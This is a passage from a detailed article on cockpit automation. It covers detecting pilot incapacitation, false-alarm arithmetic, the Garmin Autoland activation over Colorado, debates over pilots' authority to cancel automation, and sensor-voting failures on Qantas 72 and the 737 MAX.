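Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 deaths. Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which would mean preventing nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The laboratory helped develop the system, so independent confirmation would be welcome. The US Navy is convinced enough to start fitting it to Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

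Automation on an airliner could not wait as long to take control. In a 30-degree dive at 400 knots, an aircraft that pulls up at 5 g loses about 470 feet before it is level. At 2 g, closer to what an airliner can do, it loses about 1,800 feet. Both figures assume constant speed and exclude the time needed to roll upright. The automation would therefore have to act earlier, while the pilot still had more time to recover unaided, so more of its interventions would be unnecessary. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has tested a version for aircraft with limited performance, such as transports and bombers. Rutten and colleagues would require such a system for eMCO flights over very high ground, such as the Himalayas, unless airlines routed those flights elsewhere.

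A similar approach can also help prevent collisions with other aircraft. Airliners already carry equipment that issues instructions to the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Airbus offers an autopilot that follows these instructions by itself, and Autoland can follow them too.

### Why incapacitation is hard to detect

The International Civil Aviation Organization defines incapacitation as any reduction in medical fitness that is likely to jeopardise flight safety. It can be total, as in a cardiac arrest, or partial. It can also be subtle. A pilot who is short of oxygen or preoccupied may sit upright and answer questions but react slowly and judge badly. Such a pilot may not know that anything is wrong, or may deny it.

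Even other pilots are slow to notice subtle incapacitation. In a 1971 simulation study cited by Rutten and colleagues, they took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect it, and a minute and a half on average. Airlines now train crews to suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages, or to one if the aircraft has also strayed significantly from its normal flight profile. Software could apply much the same test, though the average detection time in the 1971 study is six times as long as a pilot stays usefully conscious after a rapid decompression at high altitude.

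A stopped heart would be an unmistakable sign of incapacitation if the sensor were reliable. Chest electrodes give the best signal, but they are a nuisance to wear, and movement or even talking can disturb the signal. Wristbands are more comfortable but less accurate. A camera can estimate heart rate from the face if the pilot looks towards it in suitable light. The automation has to compare subtler changes in the heartbeat with a recording of the same pilot sitting still for about five minutes, and these changes may reflect stress or workload instead of illness.

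Eye trackers can detect closed eyes, staring and changes in the pupils. Sunglasses, changing light and drooping eyelids interfere with them, and a fixed camera can't see the pilot's eyes when the pilot turns away. Electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity, can distinguish concentration from dozing. Medical versions may use 64 or more electrodes stuck to the scalp with gel, and electromagnetic fields tend to disturb them. Simpler versions fit into headphones or sit on the forehead. Infrared measurement of oxygen in the brain is less prone to interference, but responds slowly and takes a long time to calibrate.

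Making any of these detectors more selective reduces false warnings but delays real ones, so a pilot might have been asleep or dead for several minutes before the software could reliably report it. Rutten and colleagues conclude that no single instrument detects every kind of incapacitation and that designers will have to combine several. European data-protection law or the pilots themselves may prevent any monitoring of vital signs.

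A year later, Simons, Maher and colleagues found in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) that sensors and algorithms for this purpose were either unavailable or not reliable enough. Simons also worked on the EASA report, so the two papers are not fully independent.

Aircraft manufacturers have taken the easier course of monitoring what pilots touch. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor tracks the switches on the autopilot panel, display controls, flight-computer keypads and radio microphones. If no one uses them for a set time, it displays the message PILOT RESPONSE. It does not do this below 20,000 feet, in a climb or with the flaps out. In the early 2000s, Airbus was developing a similar monitor that showed a visual alert, then sounded an alarm after another minute without activity. A study with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that their inputs alone were not enough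 to detect fatigue reliably and that eye measurements might also be necessary.

Both monitors only alert the crew. Activity also doesn't prove that a pilot is well. Trains have long had dead man's switches, which apply the brakes if the driver stops operating them. In the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia, the driver's foot pedal stayed down after he was incapacitated. Drivers can also learn to operate such a switch almost without thinking.

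Some researchers propose a machine-learning system that compares the pilot's actions with what the situation requires. It would first advise the pilot of a mismatch, then give a warning as the mismatch became more urgent. This might detect a pilot who is active but confused. However, the system would need to assess unusual emergencies accurately, because the correct response to one may look like a mistake.

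### Smoke makes detection harder

A smoke mask and goggles hide most of the face. Rutten and colleagues surveyed European pilots about the signs that had made them question a colleague's fitness to fly. The most common were closed eyes, reported by 3,369 pilots, and yawning, reported by 2,427. The mask and goggles would hide both from a camera as well as from a colleague. Pilots also reported that a colleague was unresponsive (2,060) or showed inappropriate actions or reactions (1,943). The mask and goggles wouldn't hide these signs, although a masked pilot may fail to answer because the intercom isn't working.

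Activity monitors can underestimate or overestimate a pilot's ability to control the aircraft. A pilot who is flying by hand, reading a checklist and turning a selector on the overhead panel may touch none of the switches that Boeing's monitor tracks. The software would then classify the pilot as inactive at the busiest moment of the flight. A monitor that counted microphone presses would have made the opposite error on UPS 6. It would have classified the first officer as active because he kept talking on the radio, although he could not see his main instruments.

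When smoke fills the cockpit, a large button that the pilot can find by touch is a better trigger for the automation to take control than the pilot's silence alone. If the software has to judge the pilot's condition, it should combine an unanswered question with evidence from the aircraft, such as an uncorrected departure from a safe flight path. It should ask the question aloud and accept a button press as the answer. A sensor in the oxygen supply might show whether a masked pilot is breathing, but breathing does not prove that the pilot can see or think.

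### How many alarms would be false

Serious illness in flight is rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Rutten and colleagues give an upper figure of 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of them and gives one false alarm per 100,000 hours, which is ten per million. The share of activations that are genuine is then:

genuine share = (0.99 × 0.45) ÷ (0.99 × 0.45 + 10) = 0.4455 ÷ 10.4455 ≈ 4%

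An airline that flew a million hours a year would have about ten false activations each year and a genuine one roughly every two years. For half the activations to be genuine, the false activation rate would have to fall by a factor of about 22 to match the genuine rate of 0.4455 per million hours, or one in about 2.2 million hours.

Prompting the pilot before the automation takes control could reduce false activations without a better sensor. If incapacitated pilots never answered the prompt and healthy pilots answered 96% of those caused by false alarms, slightly more than half of the remaining activations would be genuine. The prompt delays the handover, though, and a 96% response rate might be hard to reach in smoke.

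| Assumptions | Genuine activations per million hours | False activations per million hours | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false alarm per 100,000 hours | 0.45 | 10 | 4% |
| One false alarm per 2.2 million hours | 0.45 | 0.45 | 50% |
| One false alarm per 100,000 hours; healthy pilots answer 99% of prompts | 0.45 | 0.1 | 82% |
| One false alarm per 100,000 hours; incapacitation rate from the pilot survey | 99 | 10 | 91% |

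The detection and false-alarm rates are illustrations, not measurements. The calculation assumes that these rates stay constant throughout a flight and that every incapacitation calls for a takeover. The second assumption is generous because stomach upsets, headaches and ear or sinus trouble cause between 50% and 70% of incapacitations. The 0.45 figure doesn't cover smoke or loss of pressure, either of which would make a genuine alarm much more likely. In their conclusion, Rutten and colleagues restate the figure as a rate per ten million hours, apparently by mistake. If that version were correct, fewer than one activation in 200 would be genuine.

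The 6,300 respondents to the survey in the last row reported taking control because of a colleague's total incapacitation about once per 10,000 flight hours on average, which is over 200 times the medical rate. Pilots who had experienced this may have been more likely to respond, and some respondents counted falling asleep as incapacitation. A detector that also had to detect sleeping pilots would have far more genuine cases to find, and waking the pilot would usually be a better response than landing the aircraft.

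A limit on missed cases does not limit false alarms. Rutten and colleagues argue that a failure to detect incapacitation under eMCO should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. At 0.45 medical cases per million hours, an aircraft with no detector would meet that limit. Simons and colleagues consider that a lone pilot's sudden loss of consciousness might be classed as catastrophic. The usual limit for catastrophic events on large aircraft is one in a billion flight hours. If all the medical cases were sudden losses of consciousness, a detector would have to catch about 99.8% of them to meet this stricter limit. Designers would be tempted to make it very sensitive, which would increase false alarms.

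### Weighing a late takeover against an unneeded one

Taking control can be justified even when only 4% of alarms are genuine. With about 22 false alarms for each genuine one, a takeover is worthwhile on average if failing to act in a genuine emergency would do more than 22 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm. A brief descent that the pilot can stop may well pass this test, but an automatic landing is harder to justify. The Air Current reports that Garmin was able to certify Autoland to lower reliability standards than an airliner's automatic landing system because an aircraft without a working pilot has little chance otherwise. An unneeded activation replaces a healthy pilot with this system, which cannot abandon a landing and try again.

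The triggers suggested in the table below are judgements based on the evidence above, not existing rules. The smoke trigger is the least certain.

| Emergency | If the takeover is late | If the takeover is unneeded | Suggested trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | The pilot may be blind or unconscious, and fire may have damaged the controls or the automation's power supply | The automation may interrupt a crew who are finding the source, or rely on equipment that the checklist is about to switch off | A button available from the first sign of smoke; otherwise an unanswered question together with an unsafe flight path |
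| Decompression | Above 35,000 feet, pilots without oxygen have about 15 seconds in which to act | The aircraft makes an unplanned descent through other traffic, which the pilots can stop | Low cabin pressure and a wait of no more than about 15 seconds before descending; a landing only if the pilots still do not respond lower down |
| Imminent ground impact | The aircraft is lost within seconds | A sudden pull-up may injure people who are not strapped in or spoil an intended manoeuvre | The last moment at which that type of aircraft can still recover, whatever the pilot's condition |

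## Whether conscious pilots can cancel the automation

A pilot can cancel Emergency Autoland at any time by pressing one button. In the only emergency the system has flown from start to finish, both pilots were conscious and neither pressed the button. Autoland and the autopilots discussed below are rule-based. The pilot associations' arguments, discussed later, are about AI more broadly, including learned systems.

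### The King Air over Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 took off from Aspen, Colorado, on a repositioning flight for Buffalo River Aviation, which managed the aircraft. It carried two pilots and no passengers. A workshop had fitted the 1984 aircraft with Autoland that February, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. As the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet, it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and emergency descent mode started automatically.

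King Air Magazine (2023) gives the settings on a King Air that Garmin used for demonstrations. If the aircraft was above 20,000 feet, the emergency descent began when the cabin air became as thin as it is at 12,500 feet, and it ended at 15,000 feet. The crew then had a minute to act before Autoland started. If the Colorado aircraft had similar settings, its pilots had time to stop Autoland both before and after it took control.

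Autoland chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), other pilots on the tower frequency heard a synthetic voice announce "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes, although the aircraft was only two miles from the airport. The King Air flew a wide circle to the south-east before lining up with the runway. The tower controller believed it had no working radio, but he cleared it to land on any runway in case somebody aboard could hear him, and kept other traffic away. The aircraft landed safely. The next day it flew to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, low enough not to need cabin pressurization.

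One of the pilots had been talking on the radio. Ryan Barstad, a corporate pilot who had just left the same airport, told AIN that he heard someone report a loss of cabin pressure on the emergency frequency. The speaker made only a couple of calls and sounded as if they were wearing an oxygen mask.

### What the operator, Garmin and the FAA said

Buffalo River's chief executive, Chris Townsley, said the pilots decided to leave the system on because they were flying on instruments among mountains in icing conditions and did not know why the pressure had failed. He also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing)" design of Garmin's emergency systems. He said the pilots monitored the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. According to Townsley, the reports of their incapacitation were wrong and came solely from the automated messages.

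The radio calls support his claim that somebody aboard was conscious, but they don't show when or why the pilots made their decision. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current reported on the flight in January 2026, so the account of a deliberate choice comes from a company with an interest in defending them.

An anonymous reader offered a harsher explanation in a comment under Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. The reader claimed that the aircraft had spent ten minutes at 18,000 feet crossing the mountains, when lower ground to the west would have allowed an almost immediate descent, and suspected that fear and poor training had incapacitated the crew. The comment is unverified, but from outside, a crew that has frozen does look much the same as one that has calmly decided to wait.

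Garmin confirmed the landing and called it the first use of Autoland from start to finish in an actual emergency. Phil Straub, who runs its aviation division, told The Air Current that Garmin had designed the system to work if the crew could do nothing, not to exclude a working crew. In June 2026 a Garmin spokeswoman was still saying that the company was learning from the event and that the system had performed as expected, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). She did not name any design changes.

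The FAA said it had certified Autoland for emergencies in which pilots cannot operate the aircraft, and that partially incapacitated pilots may also activate it. The agency opened an investigation and noted that the system had activated after the aircraft lost contact with air traffic control. The operator attributed the activation to the loss of pressure. These statements can both be true, since the FAA may have been describing only the order of events. The FAA said its findings might lead to new training or procedures, but it does not appear to have published any by October 2026.

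The FAA-approved flight manual supplement for the B200 limits the use of Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Buffalo River's defence is FAR 91.3, the US regulation that makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft and lets that pilot deviate from the rules as far as an in-flight emergency requires. The limit on "use" is also easier to apply to a pilot who presses the Autoland button than to one who leaves the system on after it starts by itself.

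### What the pilots could and could not do

Cancelling Autoland would have been easy, because a pilot can press either the red autopilot disconnect button on the control wheel or the autopilot key on the panel, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice from the UK regulator. AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System* (2019) says the display then confirms the cancellation and shows how to restart Autoland, in case a passenger cancelled it by mistake.

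However, the pilots could not take back one task and leave the rest to Autoland. Cancelling would have returned every task to them at once. They would have had to control the aircraft in cloud and possible ice, choose an airport and find a route around the mountains, while still wearing masks and wondering what had failed. They could presumably have set up the ordinary autopilot again, but that would also have taken attention.

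The radio was the clearest example. When somebody aboard presses the transmit button during an Autoland flight, the system transmits their voice on 121.5 MHz, the emergency frequency. It pauses its own announcements while they speak and for at least 30 seconds afterwards. The pilots could therefore talk only on that frequency. Max Trescott, a pilot and podcaster flying nearby, recorded one of them saying so. Another voice replied that they could not switch unless they cancelled Autoland.

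The pilots also could not correct Autoland's announcement that they were incapacitated. The Civil Aviation Authority lists five messages that Autoland can transmit, and none describes a conscious crew. In its notice, the Authority tells controllers to assume there is a medical emergency on board. A crew with a pressure failure may need different help from a crew with an unconscious pilot, so the wrong message matters even when the landing goes well.

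Autoland can't abandon a landing and go around for another attempt, so it will continue to land even if a vehicle is blocking the runway. A conscious pilot could cancel Autoland and go around by hand, but only if they knew about this limit and were watching for trouble. The Air Current found that the flight manual supplement for the B200 did not mention the limit. The supplement described Autoland only in broad terms, and its information on failures covered faults found before a flight or after an unintended activation. It was unclear whether any operator had developed formal training or procedures for pilots who supervise the system.

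A conscious pilot could also do some things that Autoland does not. On Garmin's demonstrator, Autoland ran the inflatable de-icing boots every three minutes but did not turn on the propeller heat. If the Colorado aircraft had the same limitation, a pilot who knew about it could presumably have turned on the heat without cancelling Autoland. The FAA says Autoland does not switch on the aircraft's lights or change its route when a controller asks. In 2024 the Civil Aviation Authority warned that Autoland would not follow collision-avoidance instructions, although at least some installations now can. Supervising pilots need a list of these limits for their own aircraft.

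### An impaired pilot with a finger on the button

Lack of oxygen can make people feel well, even cheerful, while their judgement fails. Some fumes, such as carbon monoxide, also impair people without much warning. A pilot in this state may notice an unexpected turn and descent, conclude that the automation has gone wrong and cancel it. An oxygen mask reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the oxygen supply can fail, as the captain's did without warning on UPS Flight 6.

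The danger varies with altitude. Above 35,000 feet, a pilot without oxygen has little time to interfere. At 23,000 feet, where the King Air lost pressure, the pilot has several minutes, according to standard training tables. For part of that time, the pilot may be able to press a button but unable to judge whether to press it.

What the automation does after a cancellation also matters. If nobody touched the controls for 20 minutes, Garmin's demonstrator displayed a message, changed it to an amber warning a minute later and started Autoland 30 seconds after that. An impaired pilot might cancel Autoland and then faint. Unless emergency descent mode started again, the inactivity trigger would take 21 and a half minutes to restart Autoland, far too long without oxygen at 23,000 feet.

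A pilot can also cancel automation without meaning to. On 17 February 2024, the co-pilot of Lufthansa Flight 1140, an Airbus A321 with 205 people aboard, had a seizure 36 seconds after the captain left the cockpit. Centrum.cz's *Jeden pilot šel na WC, druhý zkolaboval*, a Czech account of the Spanish investigation, reports that over the next 46 seconds the co-pilot's involuntary movements switched off a flight control computer and pushed a rudder pedal with a force of up to 488 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram load. The aircraft banked five degrees, but the autopilot stayed on and corrected the disturbance. In two of three similar cases the investigators examined, the autopilot disconnected, and a colleague in the other seat took over at once.

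A healthy pilot, however, may have good reasons to cancel. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, older versions of Autoland can choose an airport with a closed runway. The pilot may also know from the radio that another aircraft is in the way. If the pilot couldn't cancel the automation, nobody could correct its mistake.

Most pilots who try to cancel an automatic activation are probably healthy. Take again the illustrative detector that produces ten false activations and about 0.45 genuine ones per million flight hours. Suppose that every healthy pilot tries to cancel, and so does one in ten of the incapacitated pilots:

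healthy attempts ÷ impaired attempts = 10 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4455) ≈ 224

A system that resisted every cancellation would obstruct about 224 healthy pilots for each impaired pilot it stopped. The one-in-ten figure is a guess. After a real loss of pressure the ratio would be much lower, because the low pressure that triggers the automation also impairs the pilots. If one in five pilots who tried to cancel were impaired, the system would obstruct only four healthy pilots for each impaired one. This supports some extra protection against cancellation while the cabin air is thin, but hardly any in other situations.

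### Four ways to handle a cancellation

Garmin chose immediate override, which is hard to fault near the ground. An aircraft on a normal three-degree approach at 120 knots descends nearly 11 feet every second, so a pilot who sees a truck on the runway from 100 feet has less than ten seconds before touchdown. A ten-second delay would make the override useless, and even a three-second confirmation would use up about a third of the time.

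Requiring a confirming action, such as a second press on a different control, would prevent most accidental cancellations. It would probably have kept the random movements of a seizure from cancelling the automation, but a pilot who was short of oxygen and sure they were right could still press both controls. A harder test, such as typing in a number from the display, might stop more impaired pilots, but it would also stop a healthy pilot who couldn't see the display through smoke.

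Designers can also distinguish between pushing on the controls and pressing a button. According to AOPA's *Hands Off*, a pilot who fights Garmin's envelope protection for some time, perhaps because of disorientation in cloud, triggers level mode, which leads to Autoland unless the pilot turns it off. The pilot can do that with one press of the autopilot disconnect button. Separating the two actions is a sensible way to avoid treating every movement of the controls as a decision to take over.

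Delaying the effect of a cancellation would allow an emergency descent to continue while the pilot's judgement recovered. At 4,000 feet per minute, the descent from 23,000 to 15,000 feet takes two minutes. But if the aircraft were heading towards other traffic during those two minutes, the pilot would be unable to intervene. The pilot's judgement might also not recover fully, since 15,000 feet is still high enough to impair someone without oxygen.

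Agreement by a second person works best when that person is a healthy pilot. In June 2026 the captain of an Air Canada flight from Newark to Halifax had a medical emergency. A passenger described seeing a flight attendant drag one of the pilots out of the cockpit (Skores, *A pilot incapacitated, a crash landing and a close call*, 2026). Five passengers restrained the captain with seatbelts, and the first officer landed in Boston (IBTimes UK, *'It Was Horrifying'*, 2026). A rule requiring both pilots to agree before cancelling the automation would have helped if the captain had been able to cancel automation that the first officer was relying on. Such a rule might also help when one pilot is the danger. On a recent flydubai flight, people had to subdue a pilot in the cockpit (CBS News, *"Mayday" executive producer reacts to passenger*).

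But the second person may be absent or impaired by the same air. On the Lufthansa flight, the captain took 157 seconds to get back into the locked cockpit after first trying the door, because nobody inside answered. Many aircraft with Autoland have only one pilot. Somebody on the ground could in principle give the second approval, but the tower controller near Denver didn't know that the King Air's pilots were conscious.

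| Option | Accidental cancellation | Impaired pilot who feels well | Main cost to a healthy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate override | Not prevented; someone must restart the system | Not prevented | None |
| Confirming action | Mostly prevented | Prevented only if the test is hard | Lost seconds; a hard test may fail in smoke |
| Delay | Leaves time to notice the mistake | May allow recovery at a lower altitude | No remedy if the automation is wrong meanwhile |
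| Second person agrees | Mostly prevented | Prevented if the second person is fit | No override if the second person is absent or unfit |

The best compromise is probably a button that always returns control at once, with automation that is ready to step in again. If the cabin air was still too thin to breathe safely, a voice would ask the pilot to confirm the cancellation with another press. If the pilot did not respond within about 15 seconds, the automation would resume the descent but not the landing. The pilot could cancel again at any time, and the automation would not step back in during an approach. A confident, impaired pilot could still defeat this design by answering every prompt, but one who cancelled and then fainted would have a second chance. Before trusting the design, designers would need to test it in an altitude chamber with pilots who were short of oxygen, and check that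 repeated transfers of control did not confuse healthy pilots.

### The dispute over final authority

*AI Must Support, Not Replace* (De Vos, 2026) summarises a joint position paper by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA). The associations want pilots to be able to override AI at all times. They argue that if pilots have to answer for the outcome of a flight, they need to understand and control its systems well enough to influence that outcome. They also point out that AI can fail silently outside the conditions it was designed for, while a person may notice that something is wrong even when the data look normal. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American union, makes a similar argument about human judgement in defence of keeping a second pilot in airline cockpits.

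The King Air flight supports the argument about accountability. The Air Current judged that if the landing had gone badly, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots for using Autoland, whether or not the pilots had the information they needed to supervise it.

Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy and certification, describes a different approach, in which engineers automate every task within a function. She considers this generally safer because it reduces or removes the chance of errors between the person and the machine. Engine-control computers already work this way, adjusting fuel flow and power more consistently than a pilot could. Partial automation can leave room for fatal errors. In 1992 the crew of Air Inter Flight 148 probably entered a command while the autopilot was in the wrong mode, and 87 people died. Letting a pilot intervene halfway through an automated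 landing makes some of these errors possible again. Garmin's restrictions had a similar purpose. Straub said one of the biggest worries was that frantic passengers would interfere when no crew member was able to act.

The associations have a good answer to this. An engine computer has a narrow task with measurable targets, and a pilot will rarely know better. Choosing an airport in a storm is harder to specify, and the pilot may know that a runway is closed when the database doesn't show it. A conscious pilot may also be in the seat even when the system was designed without a role for one. Two conscious pilots were aboard the first time Autoland flew a whole emergency, and they had to interact with it through an interface meant for passengers.

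Dietrich's argument is stronger where the pilot's fitness is in doubt. An unconditional right to override covers even a pilot who is too short of oxygen to understand what the button does. That pilot has full authority over the aircraft but cannot be meaningfully accountable during the flight, a mismatch the associations themselves want to avoid. The associations could reply that automated estimates of fitness are too unreliable to justify removing that authority, and they would be right on the present evidence about detectors.

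The law does not settle the matter. FAR 91.3 gives the pilot in command authority because of their role, without requiring a test of their judgement when they use it. The rule doesn't favour cancelling the automation over leaving it on, and Buffalo River relied on it to defend leaving Autoland engaged. It also doesn't give the pilot any information. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong notes that people can be formally responsible without the time, information or technical means to control what happens. Yi would let regulators authorise automation to take some emergency decisions alone, with a review afterwards. A review can improve later flights, but it can't replace the ability to override the automation during the emergency.

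The whole-aircraft parachute on a Cirrus is a precedent for an emergency system that pilots cannot cancel. Once someone fires it, the aircraft comes down under it. Pilots argued about the parachute when it was new, and some have since used it when they might have landed normally, but Cirrus credits it with saving 270 lives. However, a person aboard decides when to fire it. Automation that started itself and could not be disengaged would deprive the pilot of the decisions to start and stop it, and the parachute's record doesn't justify that.

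Both camps could accept some changes that leave the flying to Autoland. Brandon Suarez of Reliable Robotics says his company is asking what information and capability pilots must have before anyone can hold them accountable. For the King Air crew, a "pilot responding" button could have unlocked the radios, replaced the incapacitation message and displayed a warning that the system could not go around, all while Autoland kept flying. A passenger might press the button by mistake, so it would need a guard and a way to cancel a mistaken press. Straub told Business Aviation Insider's *Advancing Safety Through Automation* (2021) that crews and computers can offset each other's limitations when designers integrate them properly. The King Air crew could do little to help the computer beyond watching it.

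## What the automation should do when its sensors disagree

A pilot deciding whether to cancel the automation needs to know whether its data are good. The automation has only its sensor readings to act on. If its airspeed reading is 90 knots too low, it may lower the nose and add power in an aircraft that was flying normally. Designers therefore fit several copies of each important sensor and program the computers to compare their readings. The systems below are rule-based, except for the learned ones discussed at the end.

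### How a computer compares three sensors

Airliners measure airspeed with pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Other sensors on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the air meets the wing. A large aircraft usually has at least three sets of these sensors. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), an accident report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, explains how the flight control computers of an Airbus A330 compare them:

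1. The computer ignores any value that the sensor unit has itself marked as invalid.
2. It finds the middle of the three values, the median.
3. It measures how far each value lies from the median.
4. If a value stays beyond a set threshold for longer than a set time, the computer rejects that source for the rest of the flight.

For most measurements the computer also uses the median in its calculations. The pilots get no warning when it rejects a source.

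Suppose an aircraft is flying at about 273 knots and, for illustration, the threshold is 20 knots and the timer is one second.

| Readings (knots) | Median | Distance from median | Result after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272, 275, 180 | 272 | 0, 3, 92 | The computer rejects the faulty probe |
| 180, 183, 272 | 183 | 3, 0, 89 | The computer rejects the healthy probe |
| 180, 183, 181 | 181 | 1, 2, 0 | The computer finds no fault |

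In the first row, the computer has an accurate speed, 272 knots, even before it rejects the faulty probe. Averaging the three readings would have given 242 knots. In the second row, ice has affected two probes similarly, so they outvote the healthy one. In the third row, all the probes have iced up and agree on a speed more than 90 knots too low.

If the threshold for disagreement between sensors is too tight, the automation would reject healthy ones, because air flows differently around different parts of the fuselage, but a loose threshold would miss a slow drift. Designers also have to choose how long a disagreement must last before the automation rejects a sensor. The A330 compares its angle-of-attack readings 25 times a second, so it could reject a sensor after a single bad reading, but then a brief electrical glitch would leave the aircraft without that sensor for the rest of the flight.

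A computer needs at least two sensors to detect a disagreement, but with only two, it can't tell which one is wrong.

### One cause, several bad sensors

Voting works well if sensors fail independently. Suppose each of three probes fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that two fail independently in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. But if one failure in a hundred also disables a second probe, double failures become about 100 times as common. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and adding more probes of the same kind does little to prevent it.

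In July 2018 an A330 took off from Brisbane at night with covers still on all three of its pitot probes. The main displays showed red flags or unrealistically low speeds, and the standby airspeed was also invalid throughout the flight, according to ATSB's *Alerts and guidance for unreliable airspeed indications on take-off* (2025). These readings were obviously wrong, but Airbus' *Safety first #26* (2018) describes a less obvious error. Ridges of ice on the lower nose can disturb the airflow and make the air data units report too low a speed.

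When Airbus developed the A330, it recognised that two similar errors in angle of attack could make the computers reject the one correct value. It judged a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable". That may be right for separate electronic faults, but such a calculation is little guide to the risk from ice, which can affect several sensors at once.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an A330 with 315 people aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet to Perth. One of its three air data inertial reference units, which supply speed, angle of attack and attitude, began to send brief false values marked as valid. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded that the unit's processor had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, but never established what triggered this.

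Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected and the captain took control. The crew received both stall and overspeed warnings, although an aircraft cannot normally fly too slowly and too fast at once. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings fluctuated while the first officer's display and the standby instruments stayed steady, so he flew by those. A message reported a fault in the inertial part of the first unit, but no message suggested a problem with the flight controls.

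Two minutes after the fault began, the aircraft abruptly pitched nose-down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The pitch-down threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A second, milder one followed less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew diverted to Learmonth and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

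A median would have ignored the false angles of attack. Airbus had avoided the median for this measurement because one sensor sits on the left of the fuselage and the other two sit close together on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong, and the median would then be one of their readings. The computer therefore averaged the left sensor and one of the right-hand sensors. If either reading differed too much from the median of all three, the computer kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

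When that time ran out, the computer used the next average without comparing it with the third sensor. On Qantas 72, one false value started the 1.2-second period and another was present when it ended. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with a false angle of 50.6 degrees and a true one of 2.3:

(50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 26 degrees

A faulty unit reported angles of attack large enough to mean a stall. Two protective functions responded and together moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 10 degrees. Each false value lasted less than a second, so the persistence timer never rejected the unit.

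The captain was flying by hand throughout both pitch-downs. The autopilot had disconnected, but the flight control computers were still between his sidestick and the elevators and were still using the bad data. He most needed to know this, and a handover message that said only "autopilot off" would have left it out.

Some limits on the protections reduced the danger. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acted only after two seconds of high readings, and the computer would have rejected the faulty unit after one second. The other function worked only at high speed. Airbus first issued new crew procedures and then redesigned the algorithm so that no single unit's false data can affect it (ATSB, 2011). The unit's manufacturer also improved its self-test. This was the only time the flaw had affected a flight path in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. None of the reviews,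 tests and simulations during development had revealed it.

### The 737 MAX accidents

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to adjust the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack. If the measured angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

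On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Indonesia's accident investigators attributed this to a faulty calibration during an earlier repair. At take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns of a stall, and alerts showed that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. The aircraft uses the angle of attack to correct its airspeed and altitude readings, so a single bad sensor looked like several faults.

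The alert for disagreeing angles of attack did not work on this aircraft, because a software error had limited it to aircraft with an optional display. The pilots had no indication that MCAS was moving the stabiliser, and their manuals did not mention MCAS. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches on his control column, then gave control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Like the autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006, the captain had been masking a problem that the next pilot had to handle.

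On 10 March 2019, the reading from the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to about 75 degrees shortly after take-off. Boeing had already published a procedure, and the crew followed part of it by switching off the electric trim. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. After they switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading, while the NTSB thought something, probably a bird, had struck the sensor.

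Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and a pilot can always counter it with the control column alone. The disagreement alert works on every aircraft, and pilots practise these failures in a simulator. Switching MCAS off is a good response when the two sensors disagree because the aircraft can fly without it. Switching off an autopilot would be harder to justify if nobody on board were fit to fly.

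Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS movement. After the accidents, airworthiness authorities asked two committees of SAE, an engineering standards body, to address such human considerations in safety assessments, according to Neogi, Graydon and colleagues in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*. The committees have begun drafting guidance, but the industry still has no established document on how to validate assumptions about what a crew will do.

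### Four responses to doubtful data

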